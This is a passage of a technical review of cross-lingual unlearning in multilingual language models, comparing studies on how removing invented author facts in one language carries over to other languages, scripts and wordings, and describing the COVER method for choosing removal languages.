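Xiang and colleagues chose five languages that let them separate the effect of script from that of language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. They taught the model the facts in one language, removed the facts about two authors in any of the five, and asked questions in any of the five. This gives a matrix of removal language against question language for each language in which the facts were taught. Their main method used DPO to train the model to say "I don't know", with retain examples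 in the same language as the forget examples.

They scored the model's written answers instead of its probabilities. A separate classifier estimates whether the model's answer $x$ and the true answer $y$ imply each other ($P_E$), contradict each other ($P_C$) or do neither ($P_N$). The score, multiplied by 100 in the results, is

$$S=\frac{P_E(x,y)+P_E(y,x)}{2}\,\bigl(1-P_C(x,y)\bigr)\bigl(1-P_N(x,y)\bigr)$$

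so refusals and wrong answers both score close to zero. Human checkers agreed with the classifier 89 per cent of the time.

The table shows how much this score changed for Qwen2.5-7B when the question was in a language in which the model learned the fact. In each cell, the first figure is for a model taught in that language alone, and the second is for a model taught in all five languages.

| Question language (starting scores) | Removed in English | Removed in Chinese | Removed in German | Removed in Russian | Removed in Turkish |
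|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93 / 95) | −90 / −88 | −7 / −11 | −17 / −39 | −13 / −13 | −16 / −32 |
| Chinese (82 / 100) | 0 / −8 | −77 / −90 | +2 / −8 | +2 / −7 | +6 / −5 |
| German (90 / 95) | −41 / −45 | −3 / −13 | −86 / −84 | −10 / −13 | −8 / −30 |
| Russian (95 / 97) | −10 / −19 | −6 / −18 | −11 / −21 | −90 / −85 | −3 / −11 |
| Turkish (99 / 92) | −55 / −49 | −17 / −13 | −29 / −28 | −16 / −11 | −95 / −87 |

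When the model has learned a fact only in German, removing it in German lowers the German score by 86 points, from 90 to 4. Removing it in English lowers the score by 41 points, to 49, about half the original score. For facts taught in Turkish, removal in English lowers the score by 55 points, compared with 95 for removal in Turkish. For facts taught in Chinese, removal in English has no effect on average, while removal in Chinese lowers the score by 77 points.

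These figures are averages over five pairs of forgotten authors, and some vary a lot from pair to pair. For facts taught in English, the 95 per cent interval for removal in Turkish runs from −3 to −29. The intervals for the other three non-English removal languages overlap it, so the row doesn't show which of the four works best.

The table leaves out questions in languages other than the origin language because, for the models taught in one language, their starting scores were at most 16, too low to show a drop as large as 41 points. Even so, these scores agree with one result from Lu and Koehn's false-news experiment, in which removal in the origin language left the falsehoods available in English. For facts taught in German, the score on English questions was 16 at the start, 10 after removal in German and 3 after removal in English.

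Results from Gemma2-9B, the second model, show that the effect of removal for a given combination of languages can differ between models. For facts taught in Chinese, removal in English lowered the Chinese score by 42 points in Gemma but didn't change it in Qwen. Some of Gemma's scores also rose sharply after removal. When the model had learned the facts in Turkish and the researchers removed them in Russian, its score on German questions rose from 18 to 48, while Qwen's rose only from 5 to 6. The increases may be the same effect that Lu and Koehn saw when falsehoods became more frequent in languages they hadn't used for removal. But each Gemma figure comes from a single run, so the increases could also be noise.

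### Script, family, syntax and training data

The Qwen model taught in all five languages gives the fairest comparison between pairs of languages, because every starting score was above 90. Removal lowered the score by an average of 42 points when the removal and question languages shared both script and family, 35 when they shared only a script, 17 when they shared only a family, and 11 when they shared neither. The equivalent averages for Gemma are 63, 36, 18 and 6. In both models, the score fell further when the languages shared a script or a family, and sharing a script had the larger effect.

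Farashah and colleagues tested three measures of distance between languages, taken from a database of language structure, as predictors of transfer. Syntactic distance, which measures how differently two languages build sentences, predicted transfer best, with a correlation between 0.35 and 0.40 depending on the method. Inventory distance, which measures how much the languages' sets of sounds differ, had a correlation between 0.22 and 0.30. The correlation for phonological distance, which compares sound patterns, was too weak to distinguish from zero.

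Syntax ranked first but is still a weak guide, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between cells. The 90 cells involve just ten languages, so they are far from independent, and the reported significance levels overstate the evidence.

Farashah and colleagues didn't include script in this comparison, but their matrices can be used to test it. Whether two languages share a script correlates with the cells at 0.46 to 0.60, higher than syntax does under all three methods. English, French and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet, though Indonesian isn't related to the other two. Under gradient difference, the cells for pairs of these languages average 0.30, compared with 0.64 for all pairs of different languages. Arabic and Farsi also share a script but belong to different families, and under gradient difference, removing a fact in either one worked better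 for the other than removing it in any third language. These comparisons rest on only eight of the 90 cells, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

Names may explain much of the effect. The facts are about people, and languages that share an alphabet spell a person's name in much the same way, so the model receives many of the same tokens. In one of Farashah and colleagues' examples, after removal in French, the model repeated a garbled "Basil Mahfouz Kaité Mahfouz Kaité" in French and also garbled the name in English. If shared names are the cause, script would matter less for content without names, such as instructions for a laboratory procedure.

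Korean is an exception that neither script nor syntax explains. Under gradient difference, removal in Korean lowered the English ratio to 0.29, compared with 0.33 for removal in French, although Korean has its own script, an unrelated grammar and a different language family. Farashah and colleagues used only one pair of forgotten authors, so the result could be due to something about those two.

The amount of training text is the least reliable of the proposed predictors. Xiang and colleagues argue that removal transfers more strongly from languages with high coverage in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), and they name English and Chinese. English fits this pattern. In the Qwen model taught in all five languages, removal in English lowered scores in the other four by 30 points on average. But removal in Chinese lowered them by only 14, less than removal in German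 (24) or Turkish (20). Aya also has exceptions. Arabic and Japanese are in the highest resource class, yet under gradient difference, removal in either transferred less than removal in any other language except Hindi. Removal in Indonesian, which is in the lowest of the study's three classes, was among the most effective. A developer can reasonably expect English to be a useful removal language, but can't assume the same of every language with plenty of text.

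### Why transfer is stronger in one direction

Removing a fact in Farsi affects Arabic more than removing it in Arabic affects Farsi. The distance between the languages can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Under gradient difference with KL, removal in Farsi left Arabic answers with 0.31 of their original probability per token, and removal in Arabic left Farsi answers with 0.46. Farashah and colleagues call the second effect marginal, but the Farsi answers lost more than half of their probability.

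The two studies offer opposing explanations. Farashah and colleagues suggest that a model represents a language more robustly when it has trained on more text in it, so when a fact is removed in English, the effect stays within English, while removing it in a lower-resource language disturbs English. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model does much of its processing in a shared space anchored in a dominant language, so removing a fact in that language should disturb all the others.

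Farashah and colleagues' figures only partly support their account. Their example is a question about Al-Kuwaiti's prize, where removing the fact in French also removed it in English, but removing it in English didn't remove it in French. On average, the same method had the opposite result, with removal in English lowering the French score to 0.25 and removal in French lowering the English score to 0.33. With KL regularisation, removal in Indonesian affected English far more than removal in English affected Indonesian (0.06 against 0.19), as their account predicts. Under the other two methods, the difference was small and in the other direction.

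The evidence for a shared space is stronger. The Qwen model that learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet removal with English examples lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. To explain this, Xiang and colleagues propose that the model can retrieve the fact when asked in English but has trouble expressing the answer in English.

Adding an instruction to answer in the language a fact was taught in raised the score on English questions about facts taught in Turkish by 33 points, and on German questions about facts taught in English by 61. Across the 20 language pairs, this gain had a correlation of 0.50 with how far removal in one language carried over to the other. So removal tends to carry further between languages when a question in one can already retrieve a fact learned in the other. One exception is the pair with the 61-point gain, where removal in German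 lowered the English score by only 17 points.

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* gives a similar explanation based on the model's weights. Transfer can be asymmetric when the weights used for a fact in two languages only partly overlap. Under either explanation, a developer has to test each language pair in both directions.

Some of the asymmetry in Xiang and colleagues' results also comes from which languages the facts were taught in. When facts were taught in a single language, removing them in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, and removing them in Turkish lowered the English score by 16. When Qwen had learned the facts in all five languages, the drops were 49 points in Turkish and 32 in English, with overlapping intervals. Gemma remained strongly asymmetric under the same conditions, with drops of 76 points in Turkish and 14 in English.

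### Does parallel teaching create separate copies?

If teaching the facts in ten languages did leave Aya with a separate copy for each language, Farashah and colleagues' matrices would reflect how they taught the facts more than how unlearning works. Xiang and colleagues' results allow a test, because they used both kinds of teaching on the same models. If parallel teaching creates separate copies, removal should transfer less to other languages in the models taught in all five. In Qwen it transferred more. Scores outside the removal language fell by an average of 13 points when the model had learned the facts only in the language of the question, and by 20 points when it had learned them in all five. In Gemma, the average fall was 29 points after single-language teaching and 20 after teaching in all five, as expected if the copies are separate. The gap was largest for Chinese questions after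 removal in English, where scores fell by 42 points after single-language teaching and by 11 after teaching in all five.

The data are therefore inconclusive. The Qwen results deserve more weight because they average over several forget sets, and they show that parallel teaching doesn't always make removal more local. Nobody has run the same comparison on Aya, so separate copies could still explain part of what Farashah and colleagues found.

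Removing a fact in one language but not another doesn't prove that the model stores a separate copy for each language. When Qwen learned facts only in Chinese, it had no English copy to remove, yet removal in English still didn't change its Chinese answers. Removal can stay within one language because it changes how the model handles questions and answers in that language, wherever the fact is stored.

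Removing facts in several languages at once gives another reason to doubt that the copies are fully separate. When Qwen had been taught facts in all five languages, removing them in English, German or Russian alone lowered the Chinese score by only 7 or 8 points. Removing them in all three together lowered it by 68, without any Chinese examples. Removing them in English, Chinese and Russian lowered the German score by 84 points out of 95. The three-language runs used three times as many forget examples as the single-language runs, so the additional training may account for part of the larger drop.

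Lu and Koehn's 20-language trial had the opposite result, but it divided the forget examples among the languages, while Xiang and colleagues used the complete forget set in each one. Although the two experiments also differ in method and content, the contrast suggests that the amount of data per language matters when a developer relies on transfer to cover the remaining languages.

### What fictional facts leave open

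In both studies, the model learned the facts by fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, with five or six passes through the data shortly before removal. In pretraining, by contrast, a model may read about a real person far more often in one language than in another, and the details may differ between languages. The model also connects that person to places, events and other people.

How this would change the matrices is hard to predict. Repetition in many contexts might give the model more ways to reach a fact, so that removal in one language would miss more of them. It might also tie the fact more firmly to representations that all languages share, so that removal in one language would have more effect in the others. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to knowledge from pretraining, and cite recent work suggesting that such knowledge responds differently to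 unlearning. The 41-point fall in German is therefore not an estimate of how unlearning with English examples would affect a model's knowledge of a real person's details.

The experiment was also small, with only 40 questions about two authors in each language. Farashah and colleagues also tried to remove stereotypes that Aya had learned in pretraining, and removing them in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. But that experiment also trained the model towards a neutral answer, so the wider transfer could come from the training target as much as from the origin of the knowledge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to remove real and invented facts with the same method and fill in the same matrix for both.

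## How far removal reaches across 174 languages

The largest of those matrices covers ten languages. Skow and colleagues tested removal in 174 combinations of language and script, from English to Kamba and Wolof. They count combinations because some languages, such as Chinese, appear in two scripts. They class 27 as high-resource, 46 as medium and 101 as low-resource.

The study used three small models: Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. It trained 27 copies of each on facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, each copy in a different language, which gave 81 trained models. It then removed a tenth of the authors from each trained model, using SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately, which gave 243 unlearned models. Another 44 came from copies of Tiny Aya that had learned the facts in three languages, bringing the total to 287. Every trained model has its own reference model.

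In the 243 main models, the forget examples were always in the language the model had learned the facts in. The results therefore show how far removal spreads from the origin language, which is a favourable starting point for a developer. Xiang and colleagues used English examples to remove a fact taught in Turkish, a case these results don't cover.

### Measuring what is left on each route

The question and the answer can each be in any of 174 languages, so each fact has 30,276 possible language pairs. Skow and colleagues scored five sets of these pairs. The first set has questions in every language and answers in the origin language, and the second reverses the two. The third and fourth do the same with English in place of the origin language. In the fifth, the question and answer are in the same language, which can be any except the origin language. The score is the probability per token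 that the model gives to the right answer.

Part of this probability comes from guessing. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's reference model often answers questions about the removed authors correctly, even some that look hard to guess. This is probably because the invented authors resemble one another. Residual access is the share of the gain from teaching that survives unlearning. It corrects for guessing by treating the reference model's score as zero. Removal is 100 per cent minus residual access. The table gives a worked example, using invented probabilities for facts taught and removed in German.

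| Question and answer in | Taught model | Reference model | Unlearned model | Residual access | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 5% | 95% |
| Russian | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 70% | 30% |
| Turkish | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −100% | 200% |

The model still has 70 per cent of what it gained in Russian, even though the probability in Russian is only 0.24, compared with the 0.90 that German started from.

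The ratio becomes unstable when the gain from teaching is small. If teaching had raised the Turkish probability only from 0.10 to 0.11, a change of 0.01 in the unlearned model's probability would move residual access by 100 points. When Skow and colleagues rank the worst languages, they exclude any in which the taught model's probability is below 0.10 or less than 0.05 above the reference model's. In one of their analyses, 36 to 117 of the 173 other languages remained, depending on the model.

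### Why every run has to stop at the same point

NPO's transfer was weak in Farashah and colleagues' experiment, but perhaps only because its removal was weak. Skow and colleagues avoid this problem with a stopping rule that lets them compare models at about the same degree of removal, which is at least 95 per cent when there is a single removal language.

In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B about 200 invented people in four languages, removed some of them in the same four, and tested four other languages. They matched the runs by tuning each method so that the model kept about 90 per cent of its original probability on the facts it was supposed to retain. In one Gemma run, the right answers in the held-out languages had a probability of 0.54 both before and after gradient ascent. The probability in the removal languages was still 0.93, so there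 was almost no removal to transfer, and this run can't show whether removal reaches other languages.

Matching on retained knowledge shows how much a method can remove for a given loss of other knowledge, which is useful when choosing a method. Measuring how far removal reaches requires runs that have removed the same amount in the removal language. Skow and colleagues' rule matches runs this way, but it doesn't limit damage, so a method that makes the model worse at everything can also pass the 95 per cent mark.

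### Removal by route

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, question and answer in origin language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal, only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal, question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Residual access in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

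A developer who checked only the origin language would see three near-perfect results. Translating only the question recovered less than a tenth of the lost access. When both the question and answer were in another language, the methods differed widely. With RMU, only 18 per cent of the other languages reached 90 per cent removal, and the worst language kept about 75 per cent of its access on average.

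These percentages don't show how much the model had gained from teaching. The average gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language and 0.09 when the answer was too, so about 0.04 and 0.03 would remain after RMU. These estimates are rough because the gains are relative to the untaught model and averaged over all languages. Still, someone trying to extract a fact might do just as well by asking in a foreign language and requesting the answer in the origin language as by using the foreign language for both. *OFMU* (2025) tested this kind of extraction on TOFU, with questions in a second language and answers in English. NPO and SimNPO performed worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, and RMU removed too little.

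RMU's poor reach may have to do with the layer at which Skow and colleagues applied it, the eighth, which is fairly early in these models. If the activations there still depend heavily on the language of the text, disrupting them for German text would do little to Russian text. They didn't vary the layer, so this remains a guess. They also write that less than 20 per cent of alternative routes close as fully as the origin-language route. That fits the RMU results, but 71 per cent of languages passed the 90 per cent mark with gradient difference, so they must either mean RMU or be using a stricter standard.

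The languages that gained the most from teaching also lost the most in unlearning. When only the question was in another language, the rank correlation between gain and loss was at least 0.86 for every model and method. The correlation is partly a result of the calculation, because gain and loss are both calculated from the taught model's probability. A language can have one of the largest losses and still keep much of its access.

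### When removal exceeds 100 per cent

Gradient difference has the highest average removal in other languages in the table, at 110.5 per cent, but 29 per cent of those languages fell short of 90 per cent removal. A figure above 100 means that the right answer has become less likely than it is in the reference model. This is over-suppression rather than success, and it can raise the average enough to hide failures elsewhere. In the invented example, removal is 30 per cent in Russian and 200 per cent in Turkish, so the average is 115 per cent even though most of the Russian access is intact.

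Over-suppression often comes with wider damage. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about recent events in ten languages, then removed some of them in one language at a time. They matched each fact to be removed with a similar one to be kept, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the right answer. On the facts to be removed, the reference model scored 0.21, while the model after gradient ascent scored 0.02 in the removal language and 0.04 in the others. But the model also lost almost all the facts it was supposed to keep, as its score on them fell from 0.76 to 0.02 in the removal language and 0.05 in the others.

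Shao and colleagues conclude that removal transfers incompletely, because scores stayed higher in the other languages than in the removal language. But with all six methods they tested, the average score in the other languages was also below the reference model's, which indicates over-suppression on average, even though individual language pairs still leaked. With gradient difference, the average in other languages was 0.14, but removal in Bengali left a score of 0.52 on English questions, while removal in English left only 0.01 on Bengali ones.

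Unlearning can also overshoot so far that the removal becomes detectable. Hwang and colleagues tested how well an attacker could tell the removed facts from facts the model had never seen, using a scale on which the reference model scores zero. In the held-out languages of one experiment, Qwen2.5 scored −60 before unlearning. After LingTea, a method designed for multilingual unlearning, it scored +75, which is further from the reference model's score than where it started. LingTea also left the right answers with a probability of only 0.07, the lowest of any method in that experiment.

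### Which languages leaked most

For 70 of the taught models, Skow and colleagues identified the language with the most residual access after each method, when the question and answer were both in that language. With RMU, it was Russian in 27 models, English in 10 and Arabic in 6. Much of this pattern comes from the 26 Llama models, where Russian was the worst language in 15 and English in 8. The English cases resemble Lu and Koehn's finding that falsehoods removed in their original language stayed available in English.

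The other two methods had no such consistent worst language. With SimNPO, Kannada was worst most often, in five models, all of them Llama. With gradient difference, North Levantine Arabic, Russian and Simplified Chinese tied at four models each, and in 12 models no language remained above the reference. With dozens of languages, the worst score partly reflects chance. Chance would produce scattered results like SimNPO's, but it wouldn't make Russian the worst language 27 times.

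Skow and colleagues note that most of the worst languages are low-resource, but so are 58 per cent of the languages in the benchmark. Only 7 of the 14 languages in their lists of the most frequent worst cases are low-resource. This gives no sign that low-resource languages are more likely to be the worst, though the rule for excluding small gains also removes many low-resource languages from the ranking.

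A model can only reveal a fact in a language it can use, which may help explain why Russian ranks so high. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, Llama scored 70 per cent in Russian, behind only English and Chinese among the 46 languages tested. Russian's Cyrillic script might also limit how much removal in Latin-alphabet languages reaches it. But Chinese, which also has a high score and a non-Latin script, was the worst language in only four RMU models, all of them Qwen.

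Hwang and colleagues looked for patterns among their held-out languages by script and by amount of training text. Some held for one model and one set of training languages, but none held generally. Each of their experiments had only four held-out languages, two in the Latin alphabet and two in other scripts, so this is weaker evidence than Xiang and colleagues' finding of a script effect.

### One language in two scripts

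Many people type Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. Skow and colleagues used this to change a question's script while keeping its language, meaning and expected answer the same. In their example, the model unlearned the genre of an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, using Romanised questions and Devanagari answers. Unlearning lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was Romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

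Suppression was much stronger when the test question used the same script as the forget examples. The likelihood of the answer differed by a factor of about 400 for SimNPO and almost 4,000 for RMU. This result held over 318 facts about 20 authors, in 16 runs with two model families, and for removal in either script. The training mainly weakened the connection from one written form of the question to the answer. It can't simply have made the model unable to produce the answer, which was the same Devanagari text throughout.

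This seems to conflict with the results by route, where SimNPO removed 91 per cent of access even when the question was in an entirely different language. The Hindi runs all ended after 100 updates, while the runs in the main benchmark continued until they reached the removal threshold. More training might have narrowed the gap between scripts, so the gap may not be the same size in other settings. It still shows that a test in Devanagari can't replace a test in Romanised Hindi.

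### Rewording the question

Skow and colleagues also reworded the English questions using 25 types of change and compared the nine types that had enough examples. After removal with SimNPO, the probability of one author's name was 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when a "What is" question put the birth date before the birthplace.

Changing the modal verb left the answer most accessible in all three model families. On questions that both versions covered, it beat the competing wordings 68 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent before removal, so this wording was already effective and unlearning reduced its advantage. The changes whose win rates rose after unlearning are more informative about what removal misses, although the increases were small. Rearranging the clauses went from 54.5 to 58.8 per cent, and switching between a question and a command went from 53.7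 to 58.1 per cent.

Other studies seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Shao and colleagues reworded each question in three ways, which changed average scores on the forgotten facts by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a much larger effect. It uses nine rewordings and prompts that place unrelated questions before the real one, and counts a fact as forgotten only if every attempt fails. This raised the measured accuracy on forgotten facts by 6 to 28 per cent across unlearning methods.

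The two results are compatible because one uses an average and the other a worst case. If nine wordings fail and one succeeds, the average barely changes, but anyone who tries enough wordings can still retrieve the fact. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts, since the same test raised the base model's accuracy by 17 per cent. A fair worst-case test would give the reference model the same number of attempts and count only the difference.

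### What full coverage should mean

On this evidence, a claim that removal covers a language should also specify the scripts people use to write it, the languages in which the model may answer, and the wordings tested. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model answered an English question with "wolves" before unlearning and with "lobos", the Spanish word, afterwards. A scorer that looked only for the English word would count the fact as forgotten.

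When Shao and colleagues forced models to answer in a different language from the question, the average score on the removed facts fell from 0.066 to 0.024. Scores also fell on facts the models were supposed to keep, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of the task. The models had learned every fact in ten languages, always with the question and answer in the same language. Skow and colleagues taught models in one language and found that answers were easiest to get in that language. Both results suggest first testing the ways of asking that most resemble how the model learned the fact.

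Testing all 30,276 routes in 25 wordings would take more than 750,000 prompts per fact, which is impractical. A practical test could use questions in each language, with answers requested in the same language, in the origin language and in English. Languages with two common scripts would need testing in both, and a sample of the routes would need several wordings. The results should include the worst cases and the share of routes that meet the target, and should count over-suppressed routes separately so that they don't offset leaks. Supplying forget examples on the same scale would be a much bigger task than testing, which is why Skow and colleagues also developed a method for choosing a few removal languages.

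### Small models and barely known languages

The three models have between three and four billion parameters, and larger models usually handle more languages. Better multilingual ability could provide more ways to retrieve a fact, or it could link the languages more closely so that removal spreads further. The benchmark can't show which effect would be stronger.

For many of the 174 languages, there was little to remove. Teaching gave Tiny Aya and Qwen meaningful access to the facts in about 65 per cent of the languages tested, and Llama in only 30 per cent. Belebele has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Llama scored 25.2 in Somali and 25.7 in Igbo, and Qwen 27.4 in Igbo. A low probability for the right answer in such a language may only mean that the model can't use the language. (Llama's 22.9 in Portuguese must have another cause, because Portuguese was among the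 languages in which it gained the most from teaching.)

Machine translation adds a similar uncertainty. GPT-5.2 translated the questions and answers, and the quality checks relied mostly on automatic scores. If a translation garbles a question, the taught model will fail it too, and the language may drop out of the worst-case ranking because it shows no measurable gain. A speaker of that language who worded the question correctly might still get the answer.

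## Choosing the languages and the example texts for removal

Someone has to write or translate forget examples in each removal language for every new request. Skow and colleagues therefore assume that a developer can supply examples in only K languages, and they look for the K that leave the least residual access in the rest. Trying every set is impractical when there are many languages, since there are 862,924 ways to choose three from 174.

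With six languages it is possible. Skow and colleagues taught Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B the TOFU facts in six languages at once, using three different groups:

- **Script-diverse:** English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese.
- **Latin-script:** English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese.
- **Low-resource:** English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, though only Nepali is low-resource in the study's own classification.

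For each of the nine pairings of model and group, they ran SimNPO with all 41 possible sets of one, two or three removal languages, then measured residual access in the languages left out. The table averages the first run of each set over the nine pairings.

| Removal languages | Best set | Average set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 82% | 91% |
| Two | 46% | 59% | 75% |
| Three | 22% | 36% | 55% |

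Adding a language helped more than choosing the languages well. An average set of three left less access than the best set of two, and even the worst sets of three did slightly better than an average set of two. The best column somewhat overstates how well the best sets work, because the best of up to 20 noisy results is partly due to chance.

Going from one language to three helped more than going from three to six. After removal in English alone, the models still gave the complete fact in 55 per cent of their written answers. That fell to 20 per cent with a well-chosen set of three languages and to 14 per cent with all six.

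### Predicting reach from harmless text

COVER, Skow and colleagues' method for choosing a set, uses the model's activations on harmless text, so a developer can apply it before any unlearning. The idea is that if a model represents a German question much as it represents the Turkish translation, an update that changes how it handles the German should also change how it handles the Turkish.

The developer takes examples from the retain set, translated into every candidate language. The TOFU trials used 200 per language, in two separate batches. For each example, the developer records the activations at the last token of the prompt. The similarity $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ between example $i$ in language $s$ and example $j$ in language $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their activations, averaged over the layers. Each example then gets a margin:

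$$\delta_{s\to t}(i)=a_{s,t}(i,i)-\max_{j\neq i}a_{s,t}(i,j)$$

An example's margin is its similarity to its own translation minus its similarity to the closest example that isn't a translation of it. If a Hindi question has a similarity of 0.80 to its Nepali translation and 0.45 to the closest other Nepali question, its margin is 0.35. If the second similarity were 0.78, the margin would be only 0.02, meaning the model would barely distinguish the translation from a question about something else.

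Averaging the margins over all the examples gives $M_{s\to t}$, which estimates how well removal in $s$ will reach $t$. For a set $S$ of removal languages, each held-out language counts only its best margin from any member of the set. The set's score is the average of these over the held-out languages $T$:

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t}$$

The following margins are invented, for a developer who has four languages and can supply forget examples in two.

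| Removal language | English | German | Hindi | Nepali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| German | 0.36 | – | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Hindi | 0.17 | 0.14 | – | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Nepali | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.33 | – | 0.18 |

The developer should choose English and Hindi, the pair with the highest score. The best margins for the two remaining languages are 0.40 for German and 0.35 for Nepali, which average 0.375. The other pairs score 0.365 (English and Nepali), 0.355 (German and Hindi), 0.345 (German and Nepali), 0.18 (English and German) and 0.155 (Hindi and Nepali). English and German have the highest averages on their own, but as a pair their best margins are only 0.20 for Hindi, from English, and 0.16 for Nepali, from German. German's high average comes mostly from its closeness to English, which doesn't help once English is also a removal language.

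Skow and colleagues call this version fixed coverage. COVER itself adds a ranker trained on the results of earlier unlearning runs. It describes each set with six numbers:

- the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the best margins across the held-out languages;
- the mean and minimum of all the margins from the set to those languages;
- the average of each held-out language's two best margins.

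The ranker gives each number a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that sets that left less access score higher. Training used the results for all 20 sets of three in each of the nine pairings, with each result averaged over five runs that had the data in different orders. This required 900 unlearning runs, but a developer who uses the finished ranker needs only the harmless text and the model.

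### Strong languages and strong sets

English was the best single removal language in eight of the nine pairings. The exception was Aya with the Latin-script group, where Indonesian did best. In those eight, removal in English still left 64 to 77 per cent of access in the other five languages.

English mattered much less in sets of three languages. It appeared in six of the nine best sets and six of the nine worst, whereas by chance it would appear in about half of each.

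The weakest single language also did not reliably predict which sets would do well or badly. In the script-diverse group, Japanese was the weakest single language for all three models, but each model's best set of three included it. Across the nine pairings, the weakest single language was in six of the best sets of three and one of the worst. With sets of two, it was in three of the best and seven of the worst.

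A possible explanation is that when removal spreads poorly from a language, removal in other languages also rarely reaches it. Supplying examples in that language deals with what might otherwise be the worst leak. That leaves one language to cover the other four with a budget of two, or two languages to cover the other three with a budget of three. Skow and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the winning sets are uncertain. When they resampled the authors, the best set of three stayed first in 24 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on the pairing.

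Repeating the 20 sets of three with five training orders gave more reliable figures. In the low-resource group, the worst set left about twice as much access as the best in every model (59 per cent compared with 29 per cent for Aya). Across all three groups, the best set left between 14 and 31 per cent less access than an average one.

Picking the best set of languages after seeing all the results exaggerates the gain. Skow and colleagues therefore also chose the best set from four training orders and tested it on the fifth, using two new groups of 20 authors to forget and the low-resource languages. The chosen set beat the average in all 30 tests, by a mean of 5.7 to 10.6 percentage points of residual access depending on the model and the group of authors, so the choice of languages matters even after allowing for luck.

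A simpler approach is to rank the languages individually and combine the top three. That takes 18 trial runs per model and needs forget examples in all six languages, which defeats the purpose of a budget. It also worked poorly in the script-diverse group. With the top three languages, Llama gave the complete fact in 32.4 per cent of its written answers, compared with 25.7 per cent using COVER's choice and an average of 28.5 per cent for three control sets. The figures for Aya were 29.8, 25.6 and 29.4 per cent, so the top three languages did no better than the controls for either model.

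For Qwen, the top three languages (English, Spanish and Chinese) tied with COVER's choice at 25.2 per cent, although they had been the worst of all 20 sets by residual access in the first run. Evidently, a set can score poorly on the likelihood of the right answer even if the model reveals no more when it writes freely.

### Choosing a set for a new request

The two new groups of authors also provided a test of whether COVER works on a new deletion request. The average choice is the mean over all 20 sets of three, which is the expected result of picking a set at random. The other columns give the reduction from that average, in percentage points.

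| Model and request | Residual access, average choice | Fixed coverage | COVER | Reusing an earlier request's best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, A | 39.2% | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Aya, B | 36.6% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen, A | 49.9% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen, B | 47.1% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama, A | 48.7% | 3.7 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Llama, B | 49.9% | 6.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

COVER cut residual access by 7.8 to 27.3 per cent in relative terms. For Aya and Qwen, the trained ranker chose the same sets as fixed coverage, so training it didn't help. For Llama, reusing the best set from an earlier request did about as well on one request and three times as well on the other. COVER's gain on Llama's first request varied widely between training orders, with a mean of 3.8 points and a standard deviation of 6.9.

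These requests were new, but the ranker's training data came from the same models and languages. The ranker isn't given language names, which limits how much it could memorise, but this test doesn't measure how well it would do with an unfamiliar model or different languages.

The ranker had a stronger result on LUME, a collection of short novels and of real and invented biographies. Skow and colleagues fixed the choice of languages in advance, then removed 173 groups of documents from Qwen. COVER selected English, Japanese and Russian, which was the best of the 20 sets in both training runs and cut residual access by 21.3 per cent. Fixed coverage cut it by 3.9 per cent, and reusing the best set from an earlier LUME request cut it by 4.9 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that the ranker helps, though it comes from one model and one request.

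A developer can reuse a set more safely if the rankings are stable. Rankings from different training orders correlated at 0.81 to 0.89 in the low-resource group and 0.66 to 0.85 in the script-diverse group, but only 0.20 to 0.45 in the Latin-script group. The Latin-script sets differed less from one another, so choosing between them mattered less. In the low-resource group, rankings for different requests correlated at 0.67 to 0.95. At 0.67, which occurred for one of Qwen's requests, the two rankings shared only one of their top five sets.

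A set of languages that suits one model may not suit another. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) removed content in one language at a time from Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, and found that the pattern and size of the transfer varied between models. In the script-diverse group, COVER chose Japanese, Spanish and Chinese for Aya, but English, Arabic and Japanese for Qwen and Llama. Repeating the calculation for each model takes little compute compared with unlearning.

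Skow and colleagues' models learned the facts in all six languages, so these results don't test Lu and Koehn's advice to combine English with the origin language. A developer who knows that a fact came from one language would have to either add that language to the languages COVER selects or use part of the budget for it, and no trial has compared these two options.

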